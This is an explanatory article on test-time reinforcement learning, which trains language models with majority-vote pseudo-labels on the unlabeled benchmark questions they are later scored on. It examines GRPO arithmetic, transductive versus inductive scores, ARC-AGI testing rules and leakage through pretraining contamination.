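# Evaluating language models trained on unlabeled benchmark questions at test time

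## How a model is trained on the questions it will be scored on

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution determined by the model's weights. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. It is good practice to keep a benchmark's questions out of the training data, and the weights normally stay fixed while the model answers. Test-time reinforcement learning deliberately departs from both practices by training the model on the benchmark's questions, without their answers, and then scoring it on those same questions.

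In April 2025, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave the practice its name and its most quoted result. Training without any true answers raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, from 12.9% to 40.2% on 30 competition problems. The unlabeled questions on which the weights change are called the adaptation set, which here is the benchmark itself, and a model scored without any such change is called a static baseline. Most of the evidence about the method comes from small open models on mathematics benchmarks, and it may not carry over to larger models or other subjects.

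### What a benchmark score counts

Four benchmarks recur in this research. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a hard American high-school competition, each with a number as its answer. AMC, in the version described in *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), has 83 problems from contests for middle and high schools. MATH-500 has 500 competition-level problems. Unlike the others, GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice, with 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% (*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, 2026).

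Because a model usually samples its tokens at random, the same question can come out right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The usual remedy is to draw several responses and average. With $k$ responses to a question, and $p_i$ equal to 1 if the $i$-th is correct and 0 if not,

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i ,$$

and the benchmark score is the mean of this over all questions. Some papers write avg@k for the same quantity, so avg@16 is pass@1 estimated from 16 responses.

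Suppose a question's true answer is 15, and eight responses end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 7 and 9. Two of the eight are right, so pass@1 for this question is 25%.

The metric maj@n instead scores only the most frequent of $n$ answers. Here that answer is 12, so the question scores zero on maj@8. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed this kind of voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that correct solutions should agree on a final answer more often than faulty ones do, even when they reach it by different routes. TTRL relies on the same hypothesis. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% without any additional training.

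A third metric, pass@k, looks like a relative of pass@1 but answers another question. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, count a problem as solved if any of $k$ samples is correct. From $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct, they estimate it as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For the eight responses above, pass@4 is 79% and pass@8 is 100%. These scores are generous, because someone who already knows the answer has to pick out the right response.

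The three scores can differ widely even for a strong model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI reported that its reasoning model scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 by pass@1, 86.7% by majority vote over 64 samples, and 90.0% by pass@64. Voting helps less when a model is mostly wrong. In the same paper, majority voting over 64 samples raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

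On a benchmark of 30 questions, each question is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. They found standard deviations in pass@1 of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on AIME 2024 and a 40-problem version of AMC, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, also shifted scores by up to 15 points. A gain of two or three points on AIME therefore deserves little trust unless the number of samples is large and the settings match.

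### Reinforcement learning when the answers are known

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a question. Training samples some responses, gives each a number called the reward, and adjusts the weights so that responses with high rewards become more probable. For mathematics, the natural reward is whether the final answer matches the correct one. DeepSeek-AI used this reward, plus one for correct formatting, to train R1-Zero without human-written solutions to imitate. During training, the model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

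A raw reward says little by itself. If every response to an easy question earns 1, the policy has nothing to prefer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), deals with this by comparing responses to the same question with one another. It samples a group of $G$ responses, computes their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and gives each response an advantage:

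$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

A positive advantage makes a response more probable and a negative one makes it less so. The full objective, in the form that *DeepSeek-R1* gives, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right],$$

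where $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The clipping removes any benefit from moving that ratio far from 1 in a single update. The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Neither device looks at whether an answer is true. That information enters through the rewards and nowhere else.

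When rewards are only 0 or 1, the advantages depend on a single quantity, the share $p$ of the group that earned a 1. Each rewarded response gets $+\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each unrewarded one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. So a rare success gets a strong push and a rare failure a strong penalty. If all the responses earn the same reward, the numerator is zero for every one of them and the question contributes no learning signal. (In practice programmers add a small constant to the denominator, as Bai and colleagues do, to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

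### The same procedure without the answers

TTRL, the procedure of Zuo and colleagues, keeps the rest of this method but replaces the true answer with a vote. It runs as follows for each question in the benchmark.

1. Sample 64 responses from the current model.
2. Extract the final answer from each, giving $\hat{y}_1,\dots,\hat{y}_{64}$.
3. Take the most frequent answer, $y$, as the pseudo-label, the answer that training will treat as correct.
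4. Give response $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not, which in symbols is

$$r_i = \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y].$$

5. Keep 32 of the 64 responses and update the weights on them with GRPO. (Voting with more responses than the update uses saves computation.)
6. Go on to the other questions, then start again from the top of the benchmark with the changed model.

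Each pass includes a new vote, so a question's pseudo-label can change as the model does, becoming more or less accurate. Training runs for 10 passes, or episodes, on MATH-500, 30 on AMC and 80 on AIME 2024, with smaller benchmarks getting more. At 64 responses a pass, the model produces 5,120 attempts at each AIME problem before it is scored.

The method sets no minimum level of agreement. If 6 of 64 responses share an answer and no other answer has more, that answer becomes the pseudo-label, and each of the 6 responses earns a reward of 1, the same as if 60 had agreed. GRPO even reinforces each of the 6 more strongly than it would each of the 60, because rewarded responses are rarer in the group. The method also needs answers that a program can extract and compare, which is one reason mathematics dominates the experiments.

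*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides rewards made from a model's own outputs into two families. One uses voting, and the other, certainty-based rewards, scores a response by how confident the model was while producing it. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards low entropy, meaning little spread in the next-token probabilities, while *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewards "self-certainty", the distance of those probabilities from a uniform distribution.

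### One question by hand

For the earlier question, whose true answer is 15, a group of eight responses can stand in for the larger samples. Four responses ended in 12, two in 15, one in 7 and one in 9. Because 12 is the most common answer, it becomes the pseudo-label. Responses ending in 12 get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean reward is 4/8 = 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5, so a reward of 1 becomes an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a reward of 0 becomes −1.

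| Final answer | Responses | Reward from the vote | Advantage | Reward from the true answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 15 (true) | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update makes the wrong answer 12 more probable and pushes the two correct responses down exactly as hard as the two stray errors, which end in 7 and 9. If the label had been the true answer, the correct responses would have been pushed up, with the strongest push in the group. Only the responses ending in 7 and 9 get the same reward they would have received with the true answer as the label.

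The error can get worse on later passes. If 12 now appears in six of eight responses, and 15 and 7 in one each, the rewarded share is 0.75 and the one correct response, 15, receives an advantage of −1.73. Once all eight responses end in 12, every advantage is zero, so the question's own rewards can't bring 15 back. Training on the rest of the benchmark may still move the model towards or away from 15 on this question, because the weights are shared across questions. If the counts of 12 and 15 had been swapped, the same arithmetic would have driven the model towards the right answer. The algorithm has no information that distinguishes the two cases.

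Whether a bigger vote would have helped depends on why 12 won. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the error of a vote into two parts. The first comes from the finite sample. The model may favor 15 overall and have produced four 12s by chance, and sampling 64 responses instead of eight makes such an accident less likely. The second is a bias in the model itself. If 12 is its most probable answer, more samples make 12 more likely to win, and in general this bias cannot be identified without outside supervision. Their analysis concerns a variant that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses instead of using GRPO, but the split applies to any majority vote. Nineteen months after TTRL appeared, they still describe the reliability of such self-generated labels as "poorly understood".

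A wrong pseudo-label sometimes does no net harm because of how the other wrong answers scatter. Still, the example shows that TTRL reinforces the model's current most common answer to a question, whether or not that answer is correct.

### The headline results

Zuo and colleagues adapted each model to each benchmark separately, starting from the original weights. They then drew 16 responses per question at a temperature of 0.6 and reported pass@1. The table gives their scores in percent, before and after adaptation. A dash means they list no result for that model on that benchmark.

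| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (non-thinking mode) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
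| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 1.3 → 3.3 | 19.7 → 28.9 | 52.4 → 57.8 | – |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |

Luck in sampling cannot explain Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on AIME. The model went from solving about four of the 30 problems on an average attempt to solving about twelve, a gain of 27 percentage points. If single runs vary by 5 to 15 points, an average over 16 of them should vary by only roughly one to four. The paper's abstract correctly reports an improvement of about 211%, but that percentage is large in good part because the starting score was low. The paper also reports that all six models in the main comparison improved by at least 105% on AIME, but its own figures for Qwen3-8B show a rise from 26.9 to 46.7, which is an improvement of 74%.

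The gains were uneven. On MATH-500, the mathematics-specialised Qwen models rose by 37 to 40 points, Llama-3.1-8B by 15, and the two Mistral models by 5 and 10. The Mistral models' scores barely changed on AIME, where a fall from 0.8 to zero is too small to mean anything. Size alone made little difference on AIME, with Qwen2.5-32B finishing within a point of Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been through expensive training in long reasoning, still rose from 51.7 to 69.2 on AIME, though with four responses per question instead of 16.

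Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tripled its AIME score, fell from 29.1 to 27.7 on GPQA Diamond. The drop is less than three questions out of 198, too small to show that the training did harm, but the model did not improve. It started only about four points above blind guessing, so a vote among its answers gave the training little to reinforce. Qwen3-8B, which started at 48.1, gained five points.

Other measurements of the same method give different figures. Bai and colleagues report that TTRL raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8 to 51.0 on MATH-500, whereas Zuo and colleagues report a rise from 43.9 to 61.6 for a model of the same name. Results also depend on the decoding method. With greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so gives one fixed answer per question, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.0 on AIME 2024 both before and after TTRL (the score before TTRL comes from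 another group's paper). Its average score over 16 samples appears to have doubled. Training is also sensitive to its settings, and two attempts on AIME 2024 with a less suitable temperature and batch size failed outright.

Each benchmark had its own training run, so the 40.2 on AIME and the 83.4 on MATH-500 come from different sets of weights. By contrast, one released model produced all the scores DeepSeek-AI lists for R1, including 79.8 on AIME 2024. Both AIME scores are called pass@1 and come from the same 30 problems, so they would appear in the same column of a table. But the model that scored 40.2 had already made thousands of attempts at each of those problems and been trained on its own majority answers to them, so it is unclear what that score means.

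## What a score on adapted questions measures

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score of 40.2% on AIME 2024 is a sound measure of how often the adapted weights solve those 30 problems, but it may be a poor predictor of how the same weights would do on next year's problems. Learning theorists distinguished these two kinds of accuracy in the 1970s, and the distinction applies to language models with only small changes.

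### Two scores and the gap between them

Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights and $Q$ a set of questions drawn from some source, such as competition problems of a certain level. An adaptation procedure $A$ takes the weights and the questions, without answers, and returns new weights $A(\theta_0, Q)$. Write $\text{acc}(\theta, S)$ for the accuracy of weights $\theta$ on a set $S$, measured here by average pass@1. The transductive score $T$ and the inductive score $I$ are then

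$$T = \text{acc}\big(A(\theta_0,Q),\,Q\big), \qquad I = \text{acc}\big(A(\theta_0,Q),\,Q'\big),$$

where $Q'$ is a fresh draw from the same source that shares no question with $Q$ and played no part in the adaptation. Both scores come from the same adapted weights. The transductive gap is $T - I$.

The static baseline is $B = \text{acc}(\theta_0, Q)$. An unadapted model should score about the same on $Q$ and $Q'$, apart from luck in the draw, so the gain over the baseline splits into a part that carries over to new questions and a part that doesn't:

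$$T - B = (I - B) + (T - I).$$

Suppose a model scores 30% before adaptation and 50% after it. If the adapted weights score 45% on fresh questions, 15 of the 20 points gained carry over, and the gap between the scores on adapted and fresh questions is 5 points. If they score 30% on fresh questions, none of the gain carries over and the gap is 20 points. The published score is 50% in both cases. With 30 questions in each set, one set may be harder than the other, so estimating the gap takes care. A small gap doesn't show that the procedure is good, because a procedure that doesn't change the weights has an expected gap of zero.

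The fresh questions have to come from the same source as the adapted ones. Zuo and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each benchmark and tested it on the others, where its scores also rose. They concluded that the method doesn't rely on overfitting. The result is good evidence that some of the gain extends beyond the adapted questions, but it doesn't show how much of the gain is specific to them. A model can improve everywhere while improving most on the questions it trained on. AIME and MATH-500 also differ in difficulty and style, so comparing gains between them doesn't isolate the effect of training on the test questions.

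*SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that extends TTRL to open-ended questions, states the setting more explicitly. It defines "fixed-set transductive TTRL", with one set of prompts for adaptation and a disjoint set for evaluation. But its held-out sets are also other benchmarks. After adapting a model to HealthBench, a medical benchmark, it tests the model on MedQA and LLMEval-Med, which again measures transfer rather than the inductive score defined here.

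### Where the distinction comes from

Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, dates transductive inference to the mid-1970s in a chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning*, edited by Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006). An inductive learner uses labeled examples to estimate a function over its whole domain. A transductive learner also gets a list of unlabeled points, and only has to label those. Vapnik's advice was "Do not estimate a function if you need to estimate values at given points." Estimating the whole function is the harder problem, and solving it first may waste scarce data.

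Vapnik gives two practical examples of transduction. In the 1970s, he and a colleague used data from one medical clinic to classify the patients of another, and transduction improved the results significantly. In the second example, a program that reads all the digits of a handwritten zip code together can adjust to the writer's handwriting, and it would construct a different rule for the next envelope.

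Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998), in *Learning by Transduction*, define transduction as inference "from particular to particular". Their experiment shows that seeing the test point does not always help. On 100 handwritten digits, each a 2 or a 7, their transductive algorithm made five errors and left one case undecided, while a standard support vector machine, which learns a general boundary between the classes, made one error. They attribute this to their algorithm's design, which maximises confidence, sometimes at the expense of accuracy.

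Thorsten Joachims applied the approach to documents in *Transductive Inference for Text Classification Using Support Vector Machines* (1999). Joachims's chapter of the 2006 book gives the example of a search engine whose user marks a few results as relevant or irrelevant. The program must then sort the remaining documents in the database, and it is judged by its error rate on exactly those documents. The program places the boundary between the classes as far as it can from both the labeled and unlabeled documents. This helps if relevant and irrelevant documents form separate clusters, but can mislead if they don't. TTRL makes a similar assumption when it treats the majority answer as correct.

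TTRL differs from the older setting in two ways. Vapnik and Joachims gave the learner some true labels, but TTRL has none, so all its information about correct answers comes from the model's earlier training. TTRL also produces weights that can be used to answer any question, while the older learner could stop once it had labeled the list. One TTRL run therefore has both a transductive score and an inductive one.

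Sun and colleagues had already trained computer vision models at test time, and Zuo and colleagues place TTRL in that line of work. Tent, a 2021 method by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, adapts a model without labels by minimising entropy. Later researchers tried a similar approach on language models, using rewards based on certainty.

### When the transductive score is the right one

Vapnik's advice suggests a defence of scoring a model on the questions it adapted to. It needs four things to be true of the person using the model:

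1. They have the questions before the answers are due.
2. The questions arrive together, as a batch.
3. They can change the weights, and can afford to.
4. They care about these questions and no others.

If all four conditions hold, the transductive score is the accuracy this person will get. Nobody has shown the model an answer, and its accuracy on other questions is irrelevant. The reasoning is valid, so one can only dispute whether the conditions hold in a given case.

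They can hold in full. For example, a company might have a week to answer 500 technical questions for a bid and never see such questions again. Adapting a model to all 500 is sensible, and the company would learn nothing it needs from a test on other questions. The most likely obstacle is the amount of computation. With the settings that Zuo and colleagues used for AIME, adapting to 30 problems requires sampling about 154,000 responses.

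An examiner sets a school examination to find out what students can do outside it. A student who received the paper a week early, without the answers, might learn a lot from working through it, but the examiner would still not treat that student's mark as comparable with everyone else's.

Chatbot users send their questions one at a time and expect replies within seconds, so the first user gets the unadapted model. The operator could train the model overnight on Monday's questions, and Tuesday's users might well benefit, but accuracy on Tuesday's questions, which the model had not trained on, would measure that benefit. A transductive score on Monday's questions would measure the accuracy of answers that no user received. Zuo and colleagues leave learning from a stream of questions like this to future work.

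A mathematician with a single unsolved problem has plenty of time and may care only about solving it, but has no batch of questions and no answer key from which to compute a score. The useful measure would be the success rate of the whole procedure on many comparable problems, adapting from the original weights each time. Even if that rate were high, the mathematician would not know whether this particular answer was right, because the vote that supplies the training signal is not an independent check on the answer.

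The last condition is the one that benchmarks usually fail to meet. The answers to AIME 2024, for example, are public, so no one needs a model to find them. People use the score to estimate a broader ability, such as skill at competition mathematics, so the inductive score is the natural one to use.

A transductive score can reasonably be read as a forecast for other batches of questions. On this reading, someone with 30 new competition problems could run the same procedure on them and expect to solve about 40%. The forecast applies to the model together with a training procedure, a computing budget and a batch of similar size and difficulty. It also assumes that nobody chose the settings by looking at AIME scores. Reporting only that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 40.2 leaves out these conditions. A reader who downloads the adapted weights and tries them on a new problem has no reason to expect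 that accuracy.

### Cases near the border

A method that leaves the weights unchanged can produce either an inductive or a transductive score. Majority voting uses only the samples for the question at hand, so it would treat a new question the same way as one in the benchmark. Its score, maj@n, is therefore an ordinary inductive score, though it takes a lot of compute. Other methods also leave the weights unchanged but let the answer to one question depend on the rest of the batch, so their scores are transductive.

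Adapting to one question at a time is harder to classify. Suppose a program starts from $\theta_0$, trains on a single question $q$, answers it, and discards the new weights before the next question. Its score is the average over questions of $\text{acc}(A(\theta_0,\{q\}),\{q\})$. Each set of weights has trained on the question it answers and may be useless for any other, so the gap between its accuracy on that question and on others could be large. But the program would adapt to a new question in the same way. It is a fixed rule from questions to answers, so its average score is a fair estimate of how it will do on new questions.

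Gammerman and colleagues wrote that their own method implicitly describes a general rule because it labels one point at a time. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* likewise calls the distinction "less than crisp" for simple predictions of a single label. The 2006 book ends with an invented debate in which one researcher uses this observation to argue that transduction can't be easier than induction. Another replies that the argument fails when there is more than one unlabeled point. The reply applies to TTRL as Zuo and colleagues ran it, because all the questions in a benchmark train the same weights.

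### ARC-AGI and training on the demonstrations

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation has had to deal with these issues publicly in ARC-AGI, its series of puzzle benchmarks. Each task shows a few demonstration pairs of grids, typically three, in which a rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a test input, and gets two attempts. As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025*, every task follows a different rule, so a solver has to learn each rule from that task's demonstration pairs.

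Some systems do this learning by training. CompressARC starts with a network of 76,000 random weights and trains it on one task for about 20 minutes on a single graphics card. It solves 20% of the evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, the original version, with no other training. This is the one-question-at-a-time case, except that the demonstration pairs include correct outputs.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient, was trained on many tasks together. It attracted wide attention in June 2025 by scoring 41% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 with only 27 million parameters. Its training data contained demonstration pairs from 960 tasks, including the 400 evaluation tasks. For an August 2025 analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the foundation retrained the model on those 400 tasks alone. The score fell only to 31%, so most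 of the performance came from training on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs.

ARC Prize nevertheless held that this was not data leakage, since the model never saw the test pairs during training. That is right for individual grids, because every solver, human or machine, receives the demonstrations while the test output stays hidden. But HRM is unusual at the level of whole tasks, because it doesn't take the demonstrations as input when it answers. It receives the test input and an identifier for the puzzle, and it can handle only identifiers that appeared in its training data. Its trained weights therefore cannot be applied to new tasks, so they have no inductive score on them.

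Others can repeat the procedure. ARC Prize ran it again, including the training, on 100 hidden tasks, and the system scored 32%, nine points lower than on the public tasks. The foundation described the drop as on the high side of normal variation, since it had not matched the two sets for difficulty, and noted that a system overfitted to the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less. Comparing the two scores is a check on whether the developers had tuned their system to the public set. It does not measure a transductive gap, because in both runs the model trained on the demonstrations of the tasks it then attempted.

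The foundation's current rules rely on the same check. Under the testing policy in force in November 2026, ARC Prize staff open a submitted program, swap in hidden tasks and run it within 12 hours. They accept a new score if the public and hidden results agree to within 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, or 3 points on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The policy has no explicit rule for or against training at test time. Its principle is that the test taker must not know in advance what the test will be. ARC Prize's rules for the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-2 also cut off internet access during evaluation. Chollet and colleagues credit training at test time with the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 competitions. The top score in 2025 was 24% on private ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

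These scores support the forecast that a defender of TTRL would like to make, because they come from running a finished procedure on a batch of questions its developers had never seen. AIME 2024 scores can't support that forecast, because the problems and answers were public before TTRL existed.

### The batch as part of the measurement

In the HRM experiment, training one model on all 400 evaluation tasks may also have raised the score. ARC Prize did not have time to train a separate model for each task, but guessed that the result would be close to CompressARC's score, which it gave as 21%. If so, roughly ten of the 31 points came from training on the other tasks.

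Older transductive methods depended on the test batch in a similar way. One version of the transductive support vector machine in the 2006 book requires the predicted classes to appear in about the same proportions as in the training data. If the training data are half positive and a batch of 100 contains 90 positives, a program that strictly enforced the rule would mislabel at least 40 positives. The same program could do very well on a balanced batch of equally easy cases. *Beyond Full-Context Accuracy* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies for the finding that results are sensitive to the size and make-up of the unlabeled test set. One of these studies, by Veilleux and colleagues, examined transductive methods in few-shot learning, where a classifier gets only a handful of labeled examples per class.

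Xiao and colleagues then isolated the effect in a task outside mathematics, matching recordings of brain activity (EEG) to images. There are 200 recordings and 200 candidate images, and a frozen model scores the similarity of every pair. The simplest rule assigns each recording its most similar image, regardless of the other recordings. Hungarian matching instead pairs recordings and images one to one to maximize total similarity, so a recording's most similar image may go to another recording if that raises the total.

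With BLUR, one of the six models tested, the simple rule was right 20.05% of the time. Matching all 200 recordings together raised this to 40.15%. The researchers then repeated the matching on random groups of these recordings, keeping all 200 images as candidates.

| Recordings matched together | Accuracy with Hungarian matching (%) |
|---|---|
| 200 | 40.15 |
| 150 | 33.36 |
| 25 | 22.02 |

The model and the similarity scores were the same in all these rows. Most of the gain came from the other recordings scored together with a given recording, probably because a small group rules out few of the 200 images. Individual answers were also unstable. For a given recording, two random groups of the same size led to the same top choice only 63% to 77% of the time, depending on the size.

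Comparisons between methods also changed. Xiao and colleagues tested six rules that use the whole batch, on six models and four reduced group sizes. In 17 of the 24 combinations of model and size, the rule that was best with all 200 recordings was no longer the best. The order of the models could also change. A model called ATM beat one called UBP, 11.50% to 10.45%, when each recording was processed separately, but UBP did better than ATM under all six batch rules.

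These methods don't change the model's weights, so we can't assume the effect is the same size in TTRL, where questions influence one another through training. In one relevant experiment, Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and adapted Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to each level separately. Scores rose from 25.9 to 71.2 on the easiest level but only from 22.3 to 39.2 on the hardest. They took the smaller gain as a sign that the model knew too little to learn from the hard problems.

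The five scores from adapting to each difficulty level separately average 64.3, whereas the same model reached 73.0 after adapting to all 500 problems together. Before adaptation the two averages were much closer, at 30.0 and 32.7. Hard problems may have gained from being trained alongside easier ones. But the levels differ in size, the decoding method may have differed between the two experiments, and a smaller set gets fewer updates for the same number of passes. Measuring the effect of training problems together would require adapting the model to the same questions in differently composed batches, with the number of updates held fixed.

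## What can leak when the answers are withheld

Information can leak into TTRL's scores even though the training uses no labels. The reward doesn't depend on the true answers, since TTRL compares the model's answers only with one another. But the unlabeled questions carry information of their own, and true answers can affect a score without passing through the reward.

The disagreement is partly about what "leakage" means. Zuo and colleagues use the word only for training on the true answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), which studies programs that search the web while they answer benchmark questions, counts a web page as contamination if it names the benchmark or contains one of its questions, with or without the answer. By that standard, exposure to the questions alone is a milder form of the same problem. But every model sees the questions when it takes the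 test, and TTRL adds training on them. If training on the scored questions raises the score, even without their answers, the gain is transductive leakage.

Four channels could raise a score in this setting, and they would affect fresh questions differently.

| Channel | Score on the adapted questions | Score on fresh questions from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| Topics and format of the questions | Rises | Rises about as much |
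| Repeated practice on the exact questions | Rises where the model's most common answer is right, falls where it is wrong | Little direct effect |
| Answers memorized in pretraining | Rises | Rises only if the pretraining data included those questions too |
| Choices guided by test accuracy | Rises | Little or no rise |

### When inputs alone bias an estimate

Statisticians face a simpler version of this problem in cross-validation, where an analyst holds back some labeled examples, fits a model to the rest, and measures its error on the examples held back. Before splitting the data, the analyst often transforms all the inputs together, for instance by rescaling them. Moscovich and Rosset (2019) showed in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* that such steps can make the error estimate badly wrong. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, however,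 permits an initial screening of the inputs that ignores the labels, on the grounds that it "does not give the predictors an unfair advantage".

The bias is the expected error on held-back examples minus the expected error on new ones. Because it is based on errors rather than correct answers, a negative bias corresponds to a positive transductive gap.

In one of their examples, each input is one of $C$ equally common categories, and each category has its own fixed response. The model predicts the response it saw in training. However, it predicts zero for any category that appears fewer than twice among all the inputs, including the single example held back. That example counts towards its own category's total, so one appearance in training is enough for a correct prediction. A new example gets no such help, because its category must already have appeared twice. With $n$ training examples,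 the bias is

$$-\frac{n}{C}\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)^{n}.$$

For 20 categories, 20 training examples and responses with a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 0.36 on the held-back example and 0.72 on a new one. The held-back estimate is half the true error, even though the preprocessing never used a response.

The bias can also make a score too low. When Moscovich and Rosset kept only the input features with the highest variance and then fitted a linear regression, the error measured on held-back examples was too high. At some sample sizes, this made a useful model look worse than one that always predicts zero. Seeing the test inputs therefore does not always inflate a score. TTRL can also lower accuracy on a question by reinforcing a wrong answer.

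In all three of their practical examples, the bias shrinks towards zero as the number of training examples grows and everything else stays fixed. They also constructed an extreme case where it never shrinks. The transformation leaves every input it has seen unchanged and replaces all others with a constant, so the error on held-back examples can be zero however badly the model does on new ones. An adapted model that had improved only on the 30 problems it practised would resemble this case. These results concern regression with labeled training data and don't estimate the bias in TTRL, but they show that we can't assume the bias is zero just because labels are absent.

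### Format and practice

A model can learn from a batch of unlabeled questions what kind of problem to expect and how to present answers so that the scoring program recognises them. This would also raise its score on fresh questions from the same source, so it adds little to the transductive gap. But it increases the gain over a static baseline that had no such preparation, and a later section covers how much of TTRL's gain it explains.

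The gains from practice are more specific to each question. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 30% of its responses, and no wrong answer is as common. Repeatedly training on the most common answer can push that share towards 100%, a gain of up to 70 points on a problem the model could already solve some of the time. The model hasn't practiced on new problems, so it does better on them only if the improved reasoning transfers.

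### Answers the model already remembers

Withholding the answers during adaptation achieves little if they were included in the model's pretraining data, the web text used for its initial training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this by giving models the first part of a benchmark problem and checking whether they reproduced the rest word for word. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text.

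| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 42.2 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 33.7 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rate is zero on the AIME 2025 problems, which appeared after Qwen2.5, and on a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025. This is strong evidence that the older problems, which include three of the four benchmarks in TTRL's main results, were in Qwen2.5's pretraining data.

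Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of the text, against 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. It may have recalled the rest of each question and then solved it, without having memorized the answer. Wu and colleagues note coherent chains of reasoning in its responses and suggest that the pretraining data included worked solutions.

*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, November 2026) supports the 60% figures but shows the limits of the test. Anand ran the test with seven models on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. Exact matching raised no false alarms when the models were given 40% or 60% of a problem's text. When they were given 80%, it flagged 8.6% of cases, often because only a stock ending such as "Find m+n" remained. The test can also miss contamination. Two models that DeepSeek had built from Qwen2.5-Math completed at most 2.6% of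 MATH-500 problems from 60% of the text, although one of them started from the model that completes 54.6%. Further training may remove a model's ability to recite a problem but leave some of the benefit of having seen it, so a low completion rate is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

Training can bring out remembered answers even when the reward doesn't favor correct ones. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and separately with rewards for matching majority answers known to be wrong. Both kinds of reward noticeably raised its accuracy on MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems.

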